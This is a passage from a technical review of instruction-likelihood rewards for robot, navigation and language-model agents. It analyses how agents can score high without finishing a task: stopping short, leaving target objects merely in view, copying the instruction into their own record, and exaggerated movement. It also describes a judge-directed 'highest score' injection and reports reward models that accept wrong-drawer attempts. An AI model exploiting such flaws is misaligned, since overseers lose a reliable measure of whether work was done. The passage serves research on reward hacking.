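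When the score is the mean probability of an instruction's n words, a single word can lower it by at most 1/n, however strongly the trajectory rules that word out. The mean also isn't the probability of the instruction, so subtracting the log prior from it doesn't give PMI. Yu and colleagues instead subtract the mean probability of the same answer without any reasoning, then set negative results to zero. Leaving out this step lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva.

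Their much larger drop of about 22 points, from replacing the mean with a likelihood, is weak evidence against the normalised product, because the test may have used the plain product. They say that lowering one token's probability tenfold lowers the reward tenfold, which is true only of the plain product. Kwiatkowski and colleagues test the normalised product more closely by comparing the mean probability with the average log probability per token. When the model gave its most likely answer, neither was consistently better. When it sampled answers from its own probabilities, the mean was about 3 to 5 points more accurate in every experiment.

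### When the empty text wins

The bias towards short strings is strongest when a system can choose the string it scores. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote a search that always finds a translation model's most probable output. When they ran it on 2,169 English sentences, the most probable German translation was empty for 51.8% of them. With a larger model, it was still empty for 25.8%.

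An empty translation has only one token, the marker that ends the text. If that marker has a probability of 0.001 at the start, the empty translation scores −6.91. A good 20-token translation with a probability of 0.7 per token scores −7.13, which is lower. Translation systems normally avoid this problem because their search keeps only a few partial translations at each step and drops the empty one early. Dividing the score by length also restored normal lengths, but the translations were slightly worse than those from ordinary search without this division. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that dividing by length doesn't fix the model's underlying fault.

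Later language models had the same problem. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) applied this kind of search to a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model and two versions tuned for chat and instructions. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that the most probable output was still often empty, especially for open-ended requests.

This matters when a system relabels a failed attempt, describes an unlabelled route or lets the agent pick its own goal. A search for the most probable description might then return "move the block" when the robot had put the red block to the left of the bowl. An agent whose instruction is fixed isn't affected, since it can't shorten the text.

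### What a longer trajectory changes

A short trajectory contains less to describe, so there are fewer plausible alternatives to the instruction, but a longer trajectory can contain the evidence that distinguishes the instruction from those alternatives. Which effect is larger depends on what the instruction asks for.

In the earlier example, the score for "open the drawer" was −1.39 with the drawer halfway open, −0.92 with it fully open and −2.59 once the robot had also moved a spoon. If these were three moments in one recording, the score would rise until the task was done and then fall. An agent that can end its own attempt would score highest by stopping as soon as the drawer was fully open. If the instruction had also mentioned the spoon, the extra footage would have raised the score. Likewise, when navigation instructions differ only in what comes after the first doorway, a route that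 ends there fits them all equally well.

The earlier divergence formula for whole trajectories also applies to the next part of a recording, x. For an agent that behaves as the scoring model expects of someone following g, the average change in the score is

E[log p(g | τ, x) − log p(g | τ), given g] = D(p(x | τ, g) ‖ p(x | τ))

This divergence is never negative, so on average more footage either raises the score or leaves it unchanged. The spoon example doesn't contradict this, because an agent told only to open the drawer would usually have stopped.

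Extra footage can also help a model judge success directly. *WorldGym* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether robots in videos had completed their tasks. GPT-4o was significantly more accurate with the whole video than with only the first and last frames.

### Length as a clue to the task

A trained scoring model could learn to recognise the task from the number of frames in the trajectory, without looking at what the robot did. Lubana and colleagues noticed this risk in their simulated tabletop tasks, where more complex tasks usually take more actions. They expect the same in real recordings, since picking something up and putting it down may take less time than walking to another room.

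If seven tasks are equally common and each has its own typical trajectory length, length alone can raise the log-probability of the right task by up to log 7, or 1.95 nats. Length doesn't identify the objects named in the instruction, but an agent could still get this increase by doing something irrelevant for the right amount of time.

Lubana and colleagues therefore made their negative training examples, the frozen and reversed recordings, as long as the originals. This stops the model from using length to separate good examples from bad ones, but it can still use length to tell one task from another. Repeating or dropping frames throughout a successful recording would directly test whether length changes the score, since the robot's behaviour would stay essentially the same.

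Giving a video the wrong instruction is a weaker test. Chen and colleagues did this with 150 successful robot recordings, using the completion question instead of the raw score. The average score fell from −1.68 with the right instruction to −5.04 with one from another task. A general preference for longer videos can't explain the drop, because each video stayed the same. A model that had learned how long each task takes would also pass this test, but that is less of a worry here because they used general-purpose models without training them on these tasks. Their question also avoids the problem of instruction length, because the model scores only the token "True".

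### Measured effects of trajectory length

The closest measurements come from Kwiatkowski and colleagues, who investigated why training had shortened their models' reasoning. They generated 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 problems and measured the correlation between the length of the reasoning and the log-probability of the correct answer.

For mathematical proofs, the correlation between length and log-probability was slightly positive across all problems pooled together, but clearly negative within individual problems. This can happen if problems that call for long reasoning also have more predictable answers. Training compares attempts at the same problem, so the negative correlation is the relevant one. For short-answer problems, log-probability also fell with length within each problem, but the correlation was slightly positive with plain probability.

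Some of this effect seems to come from an unfamiliar format. Before training, the models predicted the correct answer better directly after the question than after their own reasoning. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues first taught a model to answer after reasoning, its reasoning on proofs settled at around 100 to 200 tokens instead of about 5. A frozen scoring model that has had little training on long trajectories followed by an instruction might also penalise length, though these experiments didn't test that.

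Yu and colleagues found almost no length effect with their mean-probability reward. The average rank correlation between reward and response length was −0.06, and it was statistically significant for only 8% of prompts, compared with about 5% expected by chance. But with only eight responses per prompt, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. The result still fits Kwiatkowski and colleagues' data, where the penalty on length appeared with log-probabilities but not with plain probabilities.

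Length can also affect the score through the way a reward adds up steps. AgentBrew's credits sum to the PMI of the whole trajectory before any rescaling, so a step that raises the log-probability by one nat cancels a step that lowers it by one nat. *OPERA* (2026) instead rewards each step of self-reflection that makes the reference answer more probable, regardless of how much. A model could then gain reward by repeatedly lowering and raising that probability. *OPERA* normalises the accumulated reward to discourage long and repetitive reasoning.

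A preference for short trajectories is sometimes deliberate. In *Beyond Success and Failure*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate computers. They give shorter attempts more weight, but only among attempts that a separate check has marked as successful. They penalise a failed attempt less the longer it followed a successful one before going wrong. The full method raised the success rate of an eight-billion-parameter model by 2.8% over GRPO on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. The raw score has no such check, so any advantage it gives to short trajectories also goes to agents that stop before the job is done.

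## Behaviour that scores high without completing the task

The raw score measures how well a trajectory predicts the words of the instruction, and many of those words can become predictable even if the agent doesn't finish the task. Sometimes having the right objects in view is enough. The agent can also do everything except the last step, or write the instruction out somewhere in its own record.

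### Objects in view

Chen and colleagues found the raw score less effective on robot videos than asking whether the video completes the task. They hypothesize that an apple in the video makes the word "apple" likely whether or not the robot peels it. They report no figures for the comparison, so we don't know how much worse the raw score did, and we don't know whether visible objects were the reason.

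The mechanism is plausible, though. Suppose the instruction is "peel the apple" and the scoring model gives the words these invented probabilities:

| Video | "peel" | "the" | "apple" | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty table | 0.002 | 0.8 | 0.05 | −9.43 |
| Apple on the table, untouched | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −5.05 |
| Robot peels the apple | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −3.44 |

An apple that nobody touches earns 4.38 of the 5.99 nats between the worst video and the best. Peeling it adds only 1.61.

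If the apple stays in full view in both attempts, this does little harm to the ranking, because both robots get the same credit for it. But a robot that peels an apple will often cover it with its gripper. If that lowers the probability of "apple" to 0.1, the robot that peels the apple scores −5.52, which is lower than the score of the robot that leaves it alone.

Subtracting the score of the opening frame works better than subtracting the instruction prior:

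log p(g | τ) − log p(g | first frame)

If the apple was there from the start, the untouched apple now scores zero and the unobstructed peeling scores 1.61. This correction fails when the agent controls what the camera sees. A robot with a wrist camera could face the wall first, then turn towards the apple and gain the 4.38 nats.

Lubana and colleagues tested frozen recordings, in which the objects were in view but nothing moved. On several tasks, these scored almost as high as real recordings, which makes them better evidence than the apple hypothesis. A newer, larger scoring model might rely less on the objects.

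### Stopping just short

The 2018 navigation paper that introduced the matching critic includes two routes with their scores, both from buildings absent from the training data. In one, the instruction is to leave a room, turn left and climb to the top of a staircase. The agent stops at the target and scores 0.53. In the other, the instruction is to go down some stairs, turn left, go straight on to the laundry room and wait there. The agent stops 5.5 metres from the target, outside the three-metre limit for success, and scores 0.54.

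Wang and colleagues chose both examples because their scores were high. They say that most of the agent's actions on the second route were good and that it failed to recognise the laundry room at the end. The two routes have different instructions, so these figures don't show that the critic scores failure above success. Showing that would require the score of a route that reached the laundry room.

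A score of 0.54 is possible even if the critic detects the mistake. The laundry-room instruction has 21 words. Suppose each word has a probability of 0.6 on a correct route, and stopping short cuts the probability of "laundry" tenfold, to 0.06. If the score is the 21st root of the product of the word probabilities, it falls only from 0.60 to 0.54.

Averaging isn't the only problem, because the other words can outweigh the decisive one even in the plain sum. Suppose one agent reaches the laundry room after a detour that fits the directions less well. Another follows the directions closely but stops too early:

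| Route | Each of the other 20 words | "laundry" | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a detour, reaches the laundry room | 0.5 | 0.5 | −14.56 |
| Follows the directions, stops short | 0.6 | 0.05 | −13.21 |

Stopping short lowers the log-likelihood of "laundry" by 2.30 nats but raises that of each other word by 0.18 nats, so 13 other words are enough to make up for the loss. Neither dividing by length nor subtracting the prior would change the ranking.

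Whether this ranking is wrong depends on what the score is for. Wang and colleagues wanted their critic to reward following directions even when the agent stops slightly early, and for that purpose the second agent arguably deserves the higher score. It does not deserve it if the score is meant to measure whether the agent reached the laundry room.

The end of an instruction can also be predictable from its beginning. The scoring model predicts each word using the earlier words of the instruction, including any to which it gave a low probability. After "laundry", the word "room" is almost certain wherever the agent went. In the staircase instruction, "stairs" appears twice after "staircase", so the model could predict it fairly well even for an agent that never climbed them. As a result, only a few words have a probability that depends on how the attempt ended.

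A contrastive score can isolate those words. Suppose one scores the same route against a second instruction that has "dining" in place of "laundry". The 17 words before the change have identical probabilities under both instructions, so they cancel exactly when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is

log p("laundry" | τ, earlier words) − log p("dining" | τ, earlier words)

plus any difference in the last three words, which should be small. If the agent that reached the laundry room gives these two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, it scores 3.22. If the agent that stopped short gives them 0.05 and 0.10, it scores −0.69. The catch is that someone has to know which word matters and choose a sensible alternative.

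Instructions that forbid something are even harder to score. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that must lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without colliding with a bowl. The robot moves the lid as asked but hits the bowl. With the raw score, a visible collision would probably make the words "colliding" and "bowl" more likely, so breaking the rule could raise the score unless "without" became much less likely.

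Tian and colleagues tested three models that estimate progress from video, but did not test the raw score. All three models gave the lid attempt high rewards. In another video, a robot pours nuts from a cup and spills some beside the plate, and two of the three models kept raising their rewards during the spill.

Tian and colleagues also compared the models with human evaluators, who had scored several policies' attempts at the same task on the same robot. For picking up and placing objects, the models ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as the humans 72–77% of the time. For tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, agreement fell to 52–62% (guessing would give 50%). They blame a shortage of real failures in the training data. When they showed one of the models videos of failed attempts as examples, its rankings agreed more closely with the humans'.

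### Repeating the request

Language models are very good at repeating text that is already in their context. If the trajectory contains the instruction word for word, the scoring model treats every word of the instruction after the first one or two as nearly certain.

Suppose a 20-token instruction has a log-likelihood of −40 nats when no trajectory is given. A good attempt at the task raises every token's probability to 0.4, for a score of −18.33. A useless attempt that contains a copy of the instruction gives the first token a probability of 0.1 and the other 19 a probability of 0.98, for a score of −2.69. PMI subtracts the same −40 from both scores, so the copy still ranks higher, with 37.31 nats to the good attempt's 21.67.

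Copies of the instruction in the record hardly matter for a robot video, unless the video shows writing, but they matter a lot for language-model agents, whose records are full of their own text. An agent's record usually starts with the instruction it received, and the agent may then restate the task. Whoever computes the score has to remove at least the first copy. Masking parts of the record, as An and colleagues do for search agents, can remove some of the later copies.

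The most detailed tests of copying concern FLIP, the method from Wang and colleagues (a different group from the navigation researchers) that guesses the instruction behind a response. The guessing model reads only the response, and the reward is the overlap between its guess and the real instruction, measured by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of words in the guess that also occur in the real instruction, and R is the share of words in the real instruction that also occur in the guess. Case, punctuation and articles don't count.

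For example, if the instruction is "open the drawer and take out the spoon" and the model predicts "open the drawer", then precision is 1, recall is 2/6 (not counting "the") and F1 is 0.5. F1 also ignores word order, so "put the cup on the plate" and "put the plate on the cup" get a perfect score when compared.

Wang and colleagues tested 13 models of at most eight billion parameters on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the best of four responses. They compared FLIP with three ways of asking the same models to judge the responses: rating each one, choosing from the full list, and comparing pairs. They counted a judgement as wrong if the model failed to give a usable answer. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, with the best of the three judging methods in each row, both with and without these failures:

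| Type of question | Judge, all | FLIP, all | Judge, usable answers only | FLIP, usable answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 27.3 | 59.6 | 40.8 | 61.3 |
| Factual accuracy | 20.0 | 27.9 | 29.7 | 30.7 |
| Following precise constraints | 18.0 | 23.3 | 29.5 | 29.0 |
| Mathematics | 21.2 | 27.2 | 37.6 | 39.8 |

Random choice would score 25%. FLIP is far better at spotting off-topic responses. On the other three types, its lead is at most 2.2 points when unusable answers are excluded, although each method is then scored on a somewhat different set of questions.

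One would expect this pattern from a method that recovers instructions, because a wrong solution to a mathematics problem can reveal the problem as clearly as a right one. Wang and colleagues point out that errors sometimes change the instruction the model infers. If a response names the panda as the animal that symbolises the United States, for example, the model may infer a question about China. But many errors leave no such clue, and larger models can often do better by judging responses directly. Across six models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, directly comparing pairs of responses got 36.1% of the mathematics questions right, against 26.3% for FLIP.

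FLIP also needs enough text to work from. Wang and colleagues grouped responses as short, medium or long, and compared only responses in the same group. FLIP beat the judging methods in all three groups, with the largest gain for long responses. Wang and colleagues excluded questions with one-word answers, since a single word can fit a huge number of questions, and unsafe requests, where the right response is to refuse. A response that makes an unsafe request easy to guess may be one that complied with it.

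To test copying, Wang and colleagues inserted a paraphrase of the instruction, written by GPT-5-mini, into one of the three worse responses. They also tried inserting a demand for the highest score, which is an attack aimed at judges. FLIP remained more accurate than the judging methods, but it started well ahead of them, so copying may still have had a large effect on it. They acknowledge that nobody has trained these models to resist attacks designed for FLIP.

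They respond that few responses repeat the instruction, that simple checks can catch the ones that do, and that such responses are often good anyway. They add that the model doesn't just reproduce the repeated text, because its prediction still depends on the rest of the response.

The paper's own figures cast some doubt on the claim that repetition is rare. Before training with FLIP, the model copied the full prompt in 5.3% of its responses on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. It copied part of the prompt in 29.3% and paraphrased it in 34.3%. Training with FLIP as the reward did not make this worse. Full copies fell to 2.3% and partial copies to 20.3%, while paraphrases stayed about the same, at 35.3%.

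There is also good evidence that the guessing step matters. Wang and colleagues skipped it and directly rewarded word overlap between the response and the instruction. They used each reward to choose among responses to IFEval, another test of following instructions. A single response satisfied the instruction 54.0% of the time. Choosing the best of 16 responses by direct overlap lowered this to 52.3%, while choosing by FLIP raised it to 62.5%.

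These protections are weaker for the raw score. FLIP's model has to summarise the whole response and may leave out a copied sentence. With the raw score, the scoring model receives the real instruction one token at a time, so a copy anywhere in the record can make the next token easy to predict.

### Asking whether the task is complete

The main alternative is to stop scoring the instruction's words at all. Chen and colleagues show the model a video, followed by a statement that it completes the task, with the instruction filled in. They ask whether the statement is true, and the reward is

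log p("True" | τ, g, question)

The instruction is now part of the context, so its length and wording no longer add terms to the score. Several instructions can also be true of the same video, so a robot that opens a drawer and takes out a spoon could get a probability of 0.9 for each task, which is impossible with the raw score. An agent no longer gains by copying the instruction to make it easier to predict, since the question already contains it. The agent could still influence the answer by writing in its record that the task is finished.

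When Chen and colleagues swapped in instructions from other tasks, the log-probability of "True" fell from −1.68 to −5.04, so its typical probability was about 29 times as high with the right instruction. But an instruction from another task may name objects that aren't in the video, so this test doesn't show whether the model can distinguish a peeled apple from an untouched one.

Chen and colleagues ran a more relevant test on 156 successful and failed attempts at 23 tasks. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It was 0.939 with one model and 0.965 with another, where guessing would give 0.5.

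Those figures come from a combined score that includes the gap between "True" and "False" and a similar score for "Yes" and "No", not from log p("True") alone. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, used log p("True"), averaged over the last three points at which the model scored the video. That average reached only 0.654 with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, and 0.826 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of score probably explains much of the improvement, though other details may also have changed between the versions.

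The gap between log p("True") and log p("False") could rank videos better than log p("True") alone. Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.15 and "False" 0.05 for one video, with the rest going to other words. For a second video it gives "True" 0.20 and "False" 0.60. The second video has the higher log p("True"), though the model assigns failure three times the probability of success. The gap is 1.10 for the first video and −1.10 for the second. A practical drawback of the combined score is that it can't be computed for a single video, because it standardises each part over a whole set of trajectories.

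A model asked whether the robot succeeded may still fail to detect which object the robot used. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the reward model from *Robometer* (2026), which is trained to estimate the probability of success from video. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of several. Before training against the reward model, the robot opened the middle drawer 17.2% of the time and the upper drawer 14.1% of the time.

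Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, with a ROC-AUC of 0.850. Between successes and attempts that opened the wrong drawer, it managed only 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average:

AUC(all failures) = λ · AUC(wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) · AUC(other failures)

Here λ, the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer, is 14.1 / 82.8, or 17%. The ROC-AUC for the other failures must therefore be about 0.91. Most of them made little progress, so they were easy to recognise.

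In a related set of attempts, Luo and colleagues applied the rule that Robometer's training recipe uses to decide whether a task is finished. The rule accepted 89% of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer and 73% of the real successes. The raw score might well do no better, since opening the upper drawer matches every word of "open the middle drawer" except "middle".

A model can also report success too often. In a failure-detection test in *Robometer*, GPT-5-mini recognised every successful attempt but missed nearly all the failures, which included partial completions. This can happen even when ROC-AUC is high. If every success gets a probability of 0.95 and every failure gets 0.80, ROC-AUC is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies every attempt as a success. Anyone who uses the completion question as a filter needs some real failures to set the threshold.

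The prompt's format also affects the score. Chat models normally receive text with markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Chen and colleagues left these markers out. When they put them back, the rank correlation between the score and the order of the frames in successful videos fell from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2-8B. Gemini's API always adds such markers, which may explain why their method tracked progress less well with Gemini than with Qwen.

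Chen and colleagues also warn that scores may be noisy when success depends on a small object or a precise alignment, because the model may not detect the difference. For their progress curves, they rescale each video's scores to between 0 and 1 using that video's own lowest and highest scores. An attempt that rises from −6 to −4 and one that rises from −6 to −0.2 both finish at 1, although the first may never have completed the task, so comparing attempts requires the original scores.

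## What happens when a policy is selected or trained on the score

A score can rank ordinary attempts correctly and still fail when a system searches for the behaviour that maximises it. The scoring model's rare errors hardly matter on ordinary attempts, but a search returns whichever behaviour scores highest, and that score may be high only because of an error.

Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 gets a very high score without achieving anything. If a system picks the best of ten attempts, at least one of them will be such a trajectory about 1% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, the figure is 63%.

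Training can go further, because it changes which trajectories the agent produces. Many methods add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀. If the reward is the raw score and the penalty (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) has weight β, the best policy is

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · p(g | τ)^(1/β)

Suppose good attempts make up 30% of the agent's starting behaviour, and the scoring model gives the instruction a probability of 0.4 for each of them. Useless trajectories make up 0.1% and get a probability of 0.8, while everything else gets almost zero. At β = 1, the useless trajectories make up only 0.7% of the trained agent's behaviour, but at β = 0.1 they make up 77%. The scoring model is the same in both cases, and it ranks the good attempts above nearly everything else the agent did at the start.

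### Choosing the best of ten routes

The best evidence for optimising the score comes from Wang and colleagues, who introduced the matching critic. They used the critic's score both as a reward and to select routes for the agent to imitate. The agent practised in buildings that were not in its original training data, with instructions but no demonstrations or target locations. It produced ten routes for each instruction and was trained to imitate the one the critic scored highest.

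| Unseen buildings | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 42.5% | 61.3% |
| Average path length | 14.84 m | 9.12 m |
| Average distance from target at the end | 5.88 m | 4.17 m |

The critic provided the only feedback during this practice, although rewards based on the target's location had helped train the starting policy. When the agent practised in the original training buildings instead, its success rate in unseen buildings barely changed, at 42.8%, but its paths there still fell to 11.46 metres. So the extra successes depended on practising in the buildings used for the test. The agent apparently also practised on the test instructions themselves, so the 61.3% success rate doesn't measure how well it would follow new instructions in those buildings.

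A competent starting policy probably helped a lot. If each attempt had an independent 42.5% chance of success, 99.6% of groups of ten would contain at least one successful route. Attempts at the same instruction tend to fail together, so the real figure must be lower, but the critic would still often have had a good route to pick. If the policy succeeded only 1% of the time, again independently, 9.6% of groups would contain a success, and in the rest the agent would learn to imitate a failure.

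The agent also had few ways to find a strange route with a high score. It moved between fixed viewpoints and could take at most ten actions. The critic chose the routes during the first pass, and the agent then imitated them for a fixed number of iterations, so it could not repeatedly try variations and keep those that raised the score.

Even a rough critic can be useful under these conditions. Wang and colleagues show two failed routes that ended 13.5 and 19.6 metres from their targets and scored 0.18 and 0.17. Another ended 3.1 metres away, just outside the three-metre limit, and scored 0.51. These routes had different instructions, so their scores are only loosely comparable, but a critic like this could probably reject the worst of ten routes even if it can't detect a near miss.

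### Using the score as the only reward

The same critic worked less well as the only reward for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues say in a list of informal observations that this was "not stable", so they combined the critic's reward with one based on the target's location. They give no figures and don't describe what went wrong. The agent may have found routes that the critic scored too highly, or the reward may have been too noisy to learn from.

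No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a policy on the raw instruction likelihood alone, so this question is still open. Recent systems with related aims use other rewards:

- *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech generator that learns from captions of its own output. A language model rates how well each caption matches the instruction, and the reward multiplies this rating by a term for the spoken content. Speech in the right style but with badly wrong words therefore can't earn a high reward.
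- *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a group of mostly failed robot attempts. A model writes an instruction that describes what one of them did, and the method then rewards every attempt in the group under that instruction. Giving each attempt its own instruction would make the rewards incomparable.
- *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) rewards an agent for stopping near the target and penalises unnecessary distance, so it doesn't score the instruction's words at all.

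### Rewards for partial matches

The closest evidence on training comes from rewards that compare behaviour with language by measures other than the likelihood of the instruction. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, used the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and earning one can take a long sequence of correct moves. They took instructions for three rooms from game forums. In one room, the player must climb down a ladder, cross a conveyor belt, swing past a gap, jump over a skull, fetch a key and return to a door near the start.

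Their main baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a novelty bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. They then added a language reward. One version was a classifier, trained on 5,000 annotated clips, that judged whether behaviour matched an instruction. The other versions compared the agent's moves with predefined correct ones, which removed errors due to poor vision or bad training data:

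- Rule 1 rewards only full matches, in the right order.
- Rule 2 also gives half the reward for a partial match, such as being in the right place but taking the wrong action.
- Rule 3 gives rewards for partial matches too, and accepts instructions in any order.

The learning score below is the total number of wins during training divided by the number of episodes, so agents that learn sooner score higher. The success rate appears to be the share of training runs that reached the goal.

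| Agent | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | No wins | 0% |
| PPO, Rule 1 | 0.287 | 100% |
| PPO, novelty bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| PPO, novelty bonus, Rule 1 | 0.608 | 100% |
| PPO, novelty bonus, Rule 2 | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| PPO, novelty bonus, Rule 3 | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| PPO, novelty bonus, learned classifier | 0.069 | 16.7% |

Under Rule 2, a full match always earned more than a partial one, so in theory the agent should eventually have learned to follow the instructions in full. But partial matches are much easier to find. Suppose an untrained agent gets a full match once in 1,000 attempts, for a reward of 1, and a partial match once in five, for a reward of 0.5. Partial matches then contribute 100 times as much to its average reward. As it learns to repeat them, it may explore less and become even less likely to find the full match.

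Under Rule 3, the agent kept heading for the door because "walk left to the door" was the last instruction and the door was close to where it started. It couldn't leave because it didn't have the key.

The learned classifier did about as badly as Rule 3, and the agent's movements resembled those under Rule 2. That suggests partial matches were a large part of the problem, though a learned classifier can make other mistakes.

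Language rewards can still be useful. Without the novelty bonus, PPO failed every time, but Rule 1 was enough to make it succeed every time. In the easiest room, agents with language rewards learned faster than the baseline. Huang and colleagues point out that even perfect instruction rewards can rule out a good shortcut. In one room, the baseline agent learned to jump from a ledge instead of climbing down the ladder.

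### False positives and false negatives

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to Minigrid, where the agent visits objects in a given order, and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. The reward was the cosine similarity between a vector computed from the agent's behaviour and one computed from the instruction, which is high when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

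A false positive rewards behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction, and a false negative gives no reward for behaviour that does. In tests, the similarity between recording and instruction often stayed high when the recording was reversed, when "do not" was added to the instruction, or when only half of a two-part task was shown, even though the models had been trained on similar altered examples as negatives. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs.

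Huang and colleagues simulated both kinds of error to compare the harm they cause. They simulated false negatives by removing x% of the correct rewards, and false positives by keeping all the correct rewards but adding a small, one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. The false positives lowered the final score more.

However, the two versions may not contain equal amounts of error. If a map has 1,000 locations and ten subgoals, setting x to 20 removes two correct rewards but adds 200 false ones. The experiment shows that many small false rewards can do more harm than a few missing ones, but it doesn't show that false positives are worse in general.

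There is still good reason to worry more about false positives. While a missed reward gives an agent no particular reason to repeat what it did, an undeserved reward teaches it to repeat the behaviour, so its later experience contains more of the same error.

This also helps explain why a reward model can do well on test data and badly in training. On Crafter, one reward model had a precision of 0.985, meaning that 98.5% of the test examples it accepted were correct, and it recognised 97% of the real matches. Yet the agent trained with its reward scored 10.8, compared with 16.8 for an agent with no language reward. (The reported F1 for the model doesn't fit these two figures, so at least one of them may use a different calculation.)

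Precision depends on how common real matches are. If half the test examples are matches, a precision of 0.985 implies that the model wrongly accepts about 1.5% of the non-matches. If only one trajectory in 1,000 is a match early in training, the same error rate gives a precision of about 6%. Precision can fall further once the agent learns to produce trajectories that the model wrongly accepts.

### Discounting instructions that the model detects too often

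Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI (short for binary mutual information), makes two changes. It replaces the continuous similarity with a yes-or-no decision, using a threshold set from examples of correct behaviour, and pays for each instruction only once. It then subtracts the instruction's detection frequency:

reward = max(D − f(g), 0)

Here D is 1 if the similarity passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. f(g) is the share of time steps in the agent's previous batch of trajectories at which the model detected instruction g. A new detection of "climb the ladder" earns 0.4 if the model detected it at 60% of those steps, and 0.98 if the model detected it at 2% of them.

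This resembles subtracting the instruction prior in PMI, but f(g) comes from the agent's own recent behaviour. If the agent learns to trigger a false detection more often, the reward for it falls. But f(g) also rises when the agent gets better at the real task, so the formula lowers the reward for frequent successes as well as frequent mistakes.

The table gives results for the reward model that compares only the latest frame with the instruction. Every agent also receives the game's own reward. The scores combine success rates on the subtasks, so they can be compared within a column but not between games.

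| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Yes-or-no reward, no discount | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

On Minigrid, most of BiMI's improvement over similarity comes from the yes-or-no reward. The frequency discount adds 6.3 points there but lowers the Crafter score by 2.7. Adding BiMI to the novelty bonus helps a lot in Montezuma's Revenge but little on Minigrid. On Crafter, every version with a language reward does worse than no added reward. Huang and colleagues say fixed instructions suit the game badly because they don't cover what to do when a zombie attacks.

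None of these rewards is an instruction likelihood. Cosine similarity isn't a sum over the instruction's words, and it doesn't have to add up to 1 across instructions, so descriptions don't compete. The raw score could therefore be better or worse than cosine similarity at rejecting a particular false match. But partial matches can also raise the raw score, and an agent trained on it would have the same incentive to repeat behaviour that was rewarded by mistake.

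### Why maximising the score can exaggerate movement

The raw score also has a weakness even when the scoring model makes no mistakes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an instruction given a trajectory depends on how much more likely the trajectory is under that instruction than under the others, so a trajectory can score high even if it is an unlikely way to carry out the instruction.

Suppose two instructions are equally common. An ordinary movement has a probability of 10⁻³ under the right instruction and 10⁻⁴ under the other, so the probability of the right instruction given that movement is 0.91. A bizarre movement has probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁵, so the probability of the right instruction is 0.999. The bizarre movement scores higher even though an agent following the right instruction is a billion times less likely to produce it than the ordinary one.

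Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found this effect when they tried to make a robot's intentions clear to people. A robot reaches for one of two objects, and an observer has to guess which. Their model assumes that people expect efficient movement. If the robot has moved from S to Q and both objects are equally likely goals, the log odds of the right goal, R, over the other, O, are

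[V_O(Q) − V_R(Q)] − [V_O(S) − V_R(S)]

where V_R(Q) is the least effort needed to reach R from Q, and the other terms have the same form. The effort already spent is the same for both goals, so it cancels, however wasteful the path has been.

For example, suppose the goals lie one unit to the left and right of the robot's starting line, and effort is half the squared distance. The log odds of the right-hand goal are then twice the robot's distance to the right of that line:

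| Distance to the right | Probability of the right-hand goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 (level with the goal) | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.998 |

The robot can always raise the probability by swinging further out before coming back to the object. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that in cases like this the search for the most legible path never ends, so they limit how inefficient the path may be.

An experiment compared seven limits on exaggeration, using 297 responses from people who watched a moving dot. Viewers pressed stop as soon as they felt sure of the goal, and scored more for an early correct guess. Moderate exaggeration helped significantly, but the benefit levelled off at a limit of 40. In a follow-up with 90 people, viewers saw the first half of the path and rated their confidence. At a limit of 320, they were less confident than at 40 and more likely to believe that the robot was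 heading for neither object.

The model couldn't predict that last belief because it included only two goals. A language model that scores free-form instructions can assign probability to other descriptions, such as "wave the arm", so extreme exaggeration might lower the raw score. But this would require the scoring model to interpret strange movements correctly, and its training data may contain very few of them.

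Limiting inefficiency is one way to keep the search near ordinary behaviour. Speaker-Follower's reranking has a similar safeguard because the follower proposes every candidate. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such restriction unless its designers add one, for example by penalising departures from a policy that imitates demonstrations.

### When nearly still behaviour is easy to identify

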